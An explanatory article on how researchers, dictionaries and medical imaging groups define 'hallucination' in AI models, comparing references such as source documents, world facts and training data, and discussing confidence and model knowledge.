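# What "hallucination" means in language models, and how it is defined for different audiences

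## What does it mean to say that a language model hallucinates?

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the usual name for output that is false or unsupported. People use it mostly for the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI post, gives a typical example. OpenAI researchers asked a popular chatbot what one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, had called his doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong.

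*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, reports a variant of the test that used three chatbots instead of one. ChatGPT gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and said the dissertation was written at Harvard in 2005, while Meta's Llama gave a third title and said MIT in 2007. All three titles are wrong, and the real dissertation dates from 2001. Each title is plausible for a computer science dissertation, though, and a reader who did not already know the answer would see no reason in the text to doubt it.

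Researchers, AI companies, dictionary makers and courts all now use the word "hallucination", but they do not all use it for the same errors. Much of the disagreement comes from how language models work and where the word came from.

### How fluent text can be false

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) explains training with a toy model whose whole alphabet is the letters h, e, l and o. Training it on the word "hello" means adjusting the numbers inside the function to make "e" a little more probable after "h", then "l" after "he", and so on, many times over. Pretraining, the first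 stage of training a modern chatbot, applies the same idea to huge amounts of text. Later stages adjust the model further, often to make it hallucinate less.

Pretraining does not check sentences against the world, and as OpenAI points out, the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns patterns, so errors in things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, disappear as models grow, but birthdays don't follow one. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the most likely text after "was born on" is still a date, so the model produces one. For example, a model that Karpathy trained on Wikipedia articles closed its brackets correctly but also produced a link to a nonexistent page on Yahoo's website.

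Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that these errors come from fitting a model to language in general, not from producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. They hold that the argument also applies to systems that search for documents before answering.

### Four outputs that are easy to confuse

The simplest case of hallucination is a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Judging an output wrong requires something to check it against, which is its *reference*. Here the reference is a fact about the world, the date Kalai was born.

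An invented source is also false, but in a different way, because it doesn't refer to anything real. The University of Cambridge (2023) describes a US law firm that used ChatGPT for legal research and cited fictitious cases in court. A false citation is arguably worse than a false date, because careful readers use citations to check everything else.

A summary can make claims its source doesn't support without containing anything false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news text in which scientists doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready within the year, although clinical trials have started. The machine-generated summary states that China has already started trials, though the text never mentions China. The added claim may well be true, but the summary is judged against the document, which does not support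 it. Researchers call agreement with the given source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*. This summary is unfaithful whether or not China had started trials.

An honest "I don't know" is an *abstention*. The model declines to answer, so it makes no claim about the matter that could be false, and Kalai and colleagues class the response as valid. Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the responses. Many benchmarks nevertheless give an abstention zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

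How much the scoring rule matters is clear from two models that OpenAI compares on SimpleQA, a benchmark whose questions each have a single right answer. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model slightly ahead, though it was wrong nearly three times as often. (The figures come from the *system card* for GPT-5. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks at release.)

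A model can also express degrees of doubt between a flat assertion and an abstention. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated even if it has little knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can respond "I don't know" to every question in that language. The task is harder for a model with a little knowledge of Māori, because it has to estimate its confidence accurately for each question.

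### Where the word came from

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception that a waking person has without a corresponding stimulus from the outside world. Ji and colleagues take this definition from the medical literature and defend applying the word to language models because both kinds of hallucination seem real. Hallucinated text appears to be based on real information, and at first glance it is hard to distinguish from text that is. The analogy is loose, because a person who hallucinates is normally the one who has the false experience, whereas a chatbot's hallucination may deceive the reader. Kalai and colleagues use the word throughout their paper but acknowledge that the error is fundamentally different from anything in human perception.

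Dictionary.com's *Word of the Day* (2023) entry dates the use of "hallucination" in computer science to a 1971 paper on reading and reproducing handwriting, although histories of the term in computing often begin with a 2000 paper on enlarging photographs of faces. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, examined the early technical reports and found that the term developed separately in text processing and image processing.

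In work on text, the word meant a fault from early on. In 1982 John Tait, writing about automatic summarising, complained of a "hallucination of matches" in a program called FRUMP, which found what it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. Tait thought it would probably be better for such a program to abstain, producing no analysis and signalling that it could not cope.

In work on images, researchers wanted networks to hallucinate. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) tried to build a network that would turn a smudged fingerprint into a clean one. According to Pearson, the "hallucination" in the title was the first step, which was to get the network to produce fingerprint-like patterns from random input.

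Many histories of the term begin with *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), which describes a way to enlarge faces that are often tiny in surveillance footage. For each point of the enlarged picture, the algorithm searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that most resembled the blurred input at that spot, and borrowed its fine detail. It then computed the picture that best fitted both the borrowed detail and the original pixels. It could enlarge barely recognisable faces of 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. Baker and Kanade wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", and they meant this as a description of success. The invented detail was useful as long as the guess about what the picture showed was right. When they compared the results with the true high-resolution photographs, the algorithm beat a standard method of enlargement on faces almost every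 time, once it had enough examples. On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than the standard method.

Karpathy's use of the word falls somewhere between the two lines. He sounds amused when he writes that "the model just hallucinated" the non-existent Yahoo address, and nobody was relying on the link.

That changed with machine translation, where people do rely on the output. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited as Lee et al.), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". The researchers found these failures easy to provoke and warned that they damage users' trust. Their definition didn't depend on whether a translation was true, because a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

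Summarisation researchers adopted the same idea and made it more fine-grained. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this step to a 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues, which counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the input document did not support it, even if that part was factually correct. By 2022, the standard definition, as given by Ji and colleagues, was content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

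Defining hallucination as output that is unfaithful to its source content became less suitable after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Somebody who asks a chatbot who won a prize has usually provided no source content, so the obvious check is whether the answer is true of the world. According to Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, the word gained most of its popularity at this point, as a name for inaccuracies and factual mistakes. Its meaning was still not settled, and only 44 of the 103 research papers on hallucination that they examined defined it.

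*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) gives the common account of this history, in which "hallucination" changed from a valued feature of image models to a defect of language models. This is right about which use prevailed, but the term was used critically all along in a smaller field, since Tait's complaint is older than Mjolsness's fingerprints. Not every later use has been critical, either. Pilgram and colleagues studied artificial patient records, made to stand in for real ones in research, and counted a record as hallucinated if it matched nobody in the real population. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, and for most of the methods they tried, hallucination made no difference to how well the records served for training predictive models.

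The general public learned this use of the word as the name of a fault. Cambridge Dictionary (2023) chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year. The University of Cambridge gives the dictionary's older definition as seeming to sense "something that does not exist", typically because of illness or a drug. Under the new definition, when an artificial intelligence hallucinates, "it produces false information". Dictionary.com chose the same word that year, and CBS News (2023), in *Why dictionary.com's word of the year is "hallucinate"*, attributed the word's move into the mainstream to the technology behind apps like ChatGPT. The *Word of the Day* entry defines "hallucinate" as producing false information that is "contrary to the intent of the user" and passing it off as fact.

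Dictionary.com's definition is more careful than Cambridge's. Taken literally, Cambridge's would cover a short story that a chatbot writes on request, while Dictionary.com's excludes it because the user wanted fiction. Neither definition refers to a source, so the older technical meaning is lost. If China had in fact begun its vaccine trials, the sentence in the machine's summary would still be a hallucination under the 2020 definition, but not under either dictionary's. Conversely, a machine that faithfully summarises a mistaken article has hallucinated under Cambridge's definition, though a summarisation researcher would not call it a hallucination.

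## What must an output contradict to count as a hallucination?

Dictionaries and summarisation researchers define hallucination against different references, so their definitions classify such cases differently. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of reference: the document given to the model, facts about the world, the model's training data, and, for models that take actions, the instructions they receive and the environment they act in.

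### The source document

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence. They counted any content the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true, but allowed paraphrases of the article and inferences from it.

They then sorted the hallucinations by where the material came from. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's entry into the race for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One program's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but the program combined them wrongly, so this was an *intrinsic* hallucination. Another program called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so this was an *extrinsic* hallucination.

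Ji and colleagues kept both terms but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as their example of the Chinese vaccine trials. These definitions became the usual ones, though they classify some cases differently from those of Maynez and colleagues. The London article does not establish whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former London mayor" is intrinsic under the 2020 definition but extrinsic under a strict reading of the later one.

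A source document is a convenient reference because an annotator can check a summary against it without researching the subject. But a true statement fails the check if it contradicts an error in the source. *FaithBench* (2024), a summarisation benchmark, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. Under its definition, a model that writes "water is odorless" when summarising that passage has hallucinated.

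Maynez and colleagues showed how much this matters when they applied their definition to summaries written by people as well as by programs. Three annotators checked each summary for 500 articles. All three marked the same hallucination in between 73% and 79% of each of four programs' summaries, and in 77% of those written by BBC journalists. The journalists were presumably accurate, but their summaries introduce the article and often contain true background that the rest of it lacks. By contrast, annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google found that over 90% of the best program's hallucinations were wrong.

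Maynez and colleagues concluded that a hallucination in a summary is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. Ji and colleagues report that summarisation researchers are much less tolerant, and most of the literature treats even helpful additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

The source is also not always obvious. Ji and colleagues treat the table of numbers as the source for a program that writes up match statistics. For a chatbot, they use the conversation so far, any available background text, or both. For question answering, they use world knowledge, so checking whether an answer is faithful to the source means checking whether it is factually correct. They even count a model as hallucinating when it recites a real person's phone number from its training text, because the number is not in the input.

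### Facts about the world

Because chatbots often have no source document, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of hallucination. In a *factuality hallucination*, the output conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. In a *faithfulness hallucination*, the output departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradicts itself.

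Huang and colleagues' examples of factuality hallucination include the statement that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, which the historical record contradicts. Another is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. There is no evidence that such an animal ever lived, so there is no record of its fate, and they class the claim as a fabrication.

The faithfulness category is broader than its name suggests. It includes a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountains when the original text says the Great Lakes region, and a worked equation that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 but concludes that *x* = 3. It also includes a reply that correctly states, in English, that the capital of France is Paris when the user asked for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?"

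This classification misses very few errors, but it is so broad that "hallucination" comes close to meaning any bad answer. It covers invented animals, arithmetic mistakes, exaggeration and disobeyed instructions. Applying it also requires an authority on the facts, and facts change after a model's training ends.

### The training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to defining hallucination by world facts at all. They argue that factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They think hallucination should mean that an output is inconsistent with what the model had access to, which is its training data and the input.

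They illustrate the difference with the Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, held in 2021. The answer is out of date after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, a model that answers Paris has hallucinated, although Paris is correct. In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. A model that praises its collection of novels has hallucinated because nothing in the training data could support the description.

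Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, which excludes some errors that most people would want to include. Models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and many popular falsehoods must have support somewhere in it. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, describe a model whose training text repeatedly credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, and they count its repetition of the mistake as a hallucination.

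Both errors mislead the user, but separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Abstaining would stop a model from describing Storyhouse but would not teach it anything about Paris. A model with stale knowledge needs newer information.

Checking an output against the training data is also hard, since outsiders can rarely search it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They also invent names of animals, plants and businesses so that they can ask about things the data cannot contain. They don't use web searches to check answers, because a search could return facts newer than the model. For ordinary questions, then, an answer counts as hallucinated if it disagrees with Wikipedia, which is close to a test of factuality with one encyclopedia as the authority.

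In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues also gave "extrinsic" a second meaning, output that is inconsistent with the training data, and widened "intrinsic" to include claims that the input merely fails to support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) follows them on "extrinsic", while *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) still uses the word for claims that the supplied context does not support. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) calls an output extrinsic if it is inconsistent with "training data or reality". Adding "or reality" makes the outdated Tokyo answer count as extrinsic again, though Bang and colleagues had deliberately excluded it. Readers of recent papers therefore have to check which sense of "extrinsic hallucination" applies.

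### What an agent can see and has been told

An *agent* is a model that acts as well as writes, for instance by clicking buttons on a website or sending messages. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, to what it has already done, or to what it currently observes.

In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to send several colleagues messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson but gets the command wrong, so Mike's conversation stays on the screen. The agent acts as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the faulty command to a poor grasp of how web pages work, which makes it an ordinary error. Sending the message was a hallucinated action because the screen showed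 that Mike's conversation was still open.

Zhang and colleagues count only some wrong actions as hallucinations. An agent hallucinates if it clicks a button that isn't there, but not if it opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software. The definition excludes errors caused by bad planning or gaps in knowledge, even when they do just as much damage.

However, an output can count as a hallucination without contradicting anything. In another case, an agent is asking a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories when an unexpected question comes up, and the agent replies "1-2 weeks". Nothing it has seen supports or conflicts with this estimate, and Zhang and colleagues count it as hallucinated.

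### One definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions share a structure but differ in choices that researchers usually leave unstated. In their opening example, a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might disagree because the reply is true.

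Their definition starts from a *reference world model*, *W*, which fixes what is true for the task. Formally, *W* consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which states and histories can go together. In practice, *W* can be a document, a database, a dated copy of Wikipedia or a game. A *view function*, *V*, selects the part of *W* relevant to a given input, which in their examples is the part the model can see. A *conflict policy*, *P*, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.

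The next step is to break the output into separate claims. A *truth function*, *T*, which depends on *W* and *P*, labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output *y* for an input *x* counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

If *W* in the Holmes example includes both the passage and ordinary facts, whether the reply is a hallucination depends on *P*. The claim that Holmes has no real address is false, and so a hallucination, if *P* gives priority to the passage, but true if *P* gives priority to ordinary facts.

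In a longer example, a news article reports that an imaginary company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. *W* is the set of facts in the article, *V* is the whole article, and under *P* outside knowledge cannot override the article. The claim about revenue is true, but the summary is still a hallucination because the claim about expectations is false.

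Liu and colleagues also mark the claim about Smith's praise as false, which is less obvious. An executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company, so a cautious reader might label the claim unknown. But they include a rule in *W* that the article is a "complete and authoritative" description of events, which supports their verdict because the article contains no praise.

That rule can change whether a true statement counts as a hallucination. The BBC journalist and one of the programs in the 2020 study both gave 2016 as the year of the London mayoral election. This is correct, but the article gives no year.

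| Reference world | Status of "2016" | Hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The article, with anything it omits left open | Unknown | No |
| The article, with anything it omits treated as false | False | Yes |
| Facts about the world | True | No |

The definition extends to agents because actions imply claims. If a payment page has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", an agent that tries to click "Submit" falsely implies that such a button exists. A model can also contradict *W* without seeing it. If a model with no documents to consult is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami, it has hallucinated, because the winner was Jon Fosse.

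### Who chooses the reference?

The framework does not determine which *W* or *P* is right. Liu and colleagues accept that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree, and that open questions have no complete *W*, so somebody has to settle for a limited one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The two researchers in the Holmes example will still disagree after adopting the framework, but they will know that they disagree about *P*.

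This is an improvement for comparing studies. It helps less in judging a chatbot's answer to a member of the public, who has probably never thought about a conflict policy and expects the chatbot to work out from the question which source matters. Liu and colleagues suggest stating the policy to the model, and they leave cases where the model must infer it for future work.

In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine whether White can capture Black's queen in one move, so a program can check the claim without a human annotator. Liu and colleagues want to build tests from worlds like this, where the rules and the current state settle whether a claim is true. Such tests can show whether a model keeps track of a stated world, but most questions that people ask chatbots don't come with a complete set of rules and facts to check the answer against.

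Liu and colleagues also reply to the objection that a unified definition is unnecessary, since summarisation, question answering and agents each have their own methods for measuring and reducing errors, and these have improved without agreement on terms. They answer that a common structure helps explain results that otherwise look odd. For example, a model can improve at faithful summarising and get worse at factual accuracy, because the two tests use different choices of *W*. Looking up documents helps with factual questions but hardly at all with running code, where *W* is the state of a program. These are good reasons for every study to name its reference, but weaker reasons for a single definition, since researchers could name their references and keep their existing definitions.

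Another objection is that retrieval (fetching relevant documents for the model to read) can solve the problem. Liu and colleagues reply that retrieval changes *V*, and that a model may still misread what it retrieves.

A third group of critics regards hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, in which models answer when they should abstain. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 35% of recent papers on hallucination already define it as confident incorrectness. Liu and colleagues respond to these critics with the example of an agent that has missed the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to continue, but the task still fails. The example shows that abstaining does not make a model competent, but in using it Liu and colleagues also concede that the hallucination has gone, which is what these critics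 wanted.

The framework is narrower than some of the definitions it is supposed to unify. Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for false beliefs about the world. If an agent has correct beliefs but ignores its goal, they call this a failure to follow instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues count actions that violate the instructions as hallucinated. Huang and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when the model answers the question about France instead of translating it, but the answer, "The capital of France is Paris", contains no claim that is false under *T*.

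### Claims that nobody can check

The label "unknown" creates a larger difficulty, because the definition counts only false claims as hallucinations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. The claims about Freedstadt are false, but Liu and colleagues label the population claim unknown. If the model had given only the population, its answer would not have counted as a hallucination, even though it invented the figure.

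Huang and colleagues, by contrast, count unverifiable statements as fabrications. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers to their short questions as hallucinations because each question has an answer. The annotation rules for image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) also generally count unverifiable claims as hallucinations. Under these rules, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

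The label matters most for extrinsic hallucinations, usually defined as claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study, which used its own version of the distinction, 63% to 72% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, depending on the program, and only 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. If the source is the reference and whatever it omits is treated as undecided, much of what Maynez and colleagues set out to catch does not count as hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule.

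There are two ways to close the gap. One is to treat the source as complete, as in the TechCorp example, so that whatever it omits is false. This covers the extrinsic hallucinations, but it also makes "2016" false and again counts the BBC's journalists as hallucinating. The other is to read every sentence of a summary as also claiming "the article reports this". That added claim is false whenever the article doesn't support the sentence, even if the sentence is true. The second way seems better because it identifies what is wrong with an unsupported summary. But the verdict then depends on how someone divides the output into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to whoever designs the test.

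### A definition for medical scans

Doctors who read scans need a definition of hallucination that suits their work, and nuclear medicine imaging has its own. This field uses radioactive tracers to show processes such as glucose uptake. AI programs can clean up noisy scans, which may allow lower doses of radiation, but they can also add things that are not in the patient. In one example, an AI-generated brain image showed falsely raised glucose uptake that could have led to a mistaken diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

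Medical imaging researchers have disagreed about what counts as a hallucination, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position statement also known as the DREAM report. Some counted only added structures, while others included missing ones. Some required the error to look realistic, while others accepted dreamlike images.

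The DREAM report recommends defining hallucinations narrowly, as abnormalities or artifacts fabricated by an AI program that look realistic and plausible but do not match the patient's real anatomy or bodily function. It calls an implausible error, such as an extra organ, a "delusion". If the program replaces a real lesion with normal-looking tissue, the report calls this an "illusion", because the program has misinterpreted something rather than fabricated it.

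A scan from which a program has erased a tumour therefore contains no hallucination, although Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are clinically significant. The definitions for text similarly cover mostly what an output contains, not what it leaves out. Excluding omissions is harder to defend for a scan, because a doctor may reasonably take a clear area to mean that nothing is there.

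For cases with no true image to compare against, Xia and colleagues give a fallback definition, in which a hallucination is a structure "not supported by the measurement". This compares the output with the scanner's data instead of the patient's body, or in the terms of text research, tests faithfulness instead of factuality. If a program adds a lesion that the data do not support, and the patient turns out to have one in that spot, the lesion is a hallucination under the fallback definition but not under the main one.

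## Must the model sound sure, and does it matter what it knows?

Xia and colleagues count a false structure in a medical scan as a hallucination only if it looks realistic. Some definitions for text similarly count a wrong answer only if the model sounds sure of it. Other researchers also ask whether the model could have answered correctly. Two people who agree on the reference and the facts can still disagree about whether a model has hallucinated, because they can disagree about either of these conditions.

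### Is a hedged mistake a hallucination?

Under the grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), any specific guess counts as a hallucination, even if it is hedged or happens to be correct. For example, if a user asks for the name of a musician's brother, which is Peter, and a chatbot replies, "I am not sure, but his name might be John," the reply counts as a hallucination.

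Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for the opposite rule, reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". They regard a hedged mistake as a hypothesis. They point out that people trust a doctor for telling a diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything.

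Counting hedged guesses as hallucinations makes sense when a model has no way to determine the answer, because it has made up its answer whether or not it hedges. The count is less useful for measuring harm, since "I am not sure" gives the reader a reason to check.

Yona and colleagues also have a practical reason for their rule. In their simulation, a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly can cut that to 5% by abstaining only if it also withholds 52% of its correct answers. The simulated model is well calibrated, but calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that puts 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. If a hedged error is not a hallucination, the model can keep its doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful.

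If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model could avoid hallucinating by hedging every answer. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues require hedges to match the model's *intrinsic uncertainty*, roughly how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model that would repeat the same wrong answer every time has no such uncertainty to express. They call its errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. On a plain reading of their definition, these are still hallucinations because they are confident and wrong.

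### What researchers say and what they measure

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Hazel Kim and colleagues also define hallucination as confident incorrectness. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so only the wording matters. They argue that requiring errors to be plausible would exclude almost nothing, because nearly everything a modern model writes is fluent. Confident wrong answers are also more dangerous than hedged ones, because the reader gets no cue to check them.

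Kim and colleagues examined the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title that appeared at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output inconsistent with itself.

A paper's definition of hallucination doesn't always match its method. Many detectors estimate how uncertain a model is and flag the uncertain answers, which is poorly suited to finding confident errors. Kim and colleagues report that 23% of the papers (21) treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. That count includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it, but excludes four that draw the distinction and define hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output. Even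 among the 32 papers that define hallucination as confident error, only 15 draw the distinction.

Researchers mostly think it matters what the model knows. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who answered before seeing the team's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The volunteers may care more about definitions than their colleagues do, but that would not explain why so few had made the distinction in their own work.

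The survey also asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations. The most popular choice, picked by 19 of the 24, was whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and misapplies it.

### Could the model have answered correctly?

Kim and colleagues propose a *re-elicitation test* to tell these cases apart. If a model gets a question wrong, the tester asks it repeatedly, rewording the question without adding hints, varying the instructions, and changing how randomly the model picks words. If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If none does, but the model expresses doubt at least once, the label is *expressed uncertainty*. If every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*. Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations.

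This table shows how the labels work, using a question from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) about which well-known band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The right answer is Oasis. The responses are made up, and a real test would use many more attempts.

| Original question | Reworded question | Reworded, with an invitation to say "I don't know" | Label |
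|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | (not needed) | (not needed) | Correct |
| The Smiths | Oasis | The Smiths | Semantic illusion |
| The Smiths | Joy Division | The Smiths | Confabulation |
| The Smiths | Joy Division | I don't know | Expressed uncertainty |
| I don't know | Oasis | Oasis | Semantic illusion |

"Semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented content, and some researchers want it to replace "hallucination".

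The last two rows of the table show a difficulty with the labels, which describe what testers can get a model to say about a question rather than whether a particular answer misled anyone. A user who asks only the original question and reads "The Smiths" sees a confident error with no cue to check it. Yet if the model would have admitted doubt under another instruction, the error is labeled expressed uncertainty and is not a hallucination. If a model instead replies "I don't know" to the original question but gets a rewording right, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as hallucination, although the model told the user nothing false. This happens because the formal definition treats an abstention as a failure to answer correctly.

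Kim and colleagues ran the test on trivia and other short factual questions with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for a short answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of errors that count as hallucinations dropped from 98% to 68%, even though the models' answers to the original questions were the same.

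The labels also depend on which rewordings the tester tries. An extra rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts whatever the model answers later. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge the model can't access. In their tests, the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

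"Knowledge" has a rather weak meaning here. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the right answer more probable. This rules out accidental hints but not luck, since a model that guesses among a few well-known Manchester bands will eventually name Oasis.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

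Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are also far smaller than the leading chatbots, which may have different reasons for going wrong. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say that a model *encodes* a fact if it usually supplies the missing answer when given the passage that leads up to it. The model *knows* the fact only if it usually gets each of four separate questions right, two of which run in the reverse direction. (Asking where Oasis played their first gig reverses the question about the Boardwalk.)

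By this measure, the leading models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, is now the main obstacle.

The two studies set very different standards for knowledge. Kim and colleagues accept a single correct answer as evidence of knowledge but forbid hints, whereas Calderon and colleagues supply passages that average over 100 words and may considerably help a model recall the fact. The same error could therefore be a confabulation in one study and a failure to recall an encoded fact in the other. "Confabulation" does not imply that the fact is absent, since Kim and colleagues say it may be either absent or inaccessible.

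Other work suggests that inaccessible facts are common. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes research by Gekhman and colleagues on correct answers that a model scores above every alternative but still fails to produce after extensive sampling. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses, can make a model's rare correct answers reliable without teaching it new facts. A model's knowledge depends partly on how hard someone tries to get it out, so any definition of hallucination that requires the model to know the correct answer depends on this too.

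### How fourteen methods fared

The distinction would still be useful if different errors needed different remedies. Kim and colleagues tested this by running 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on their labelled questions. The clearest difference was in correction. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%.

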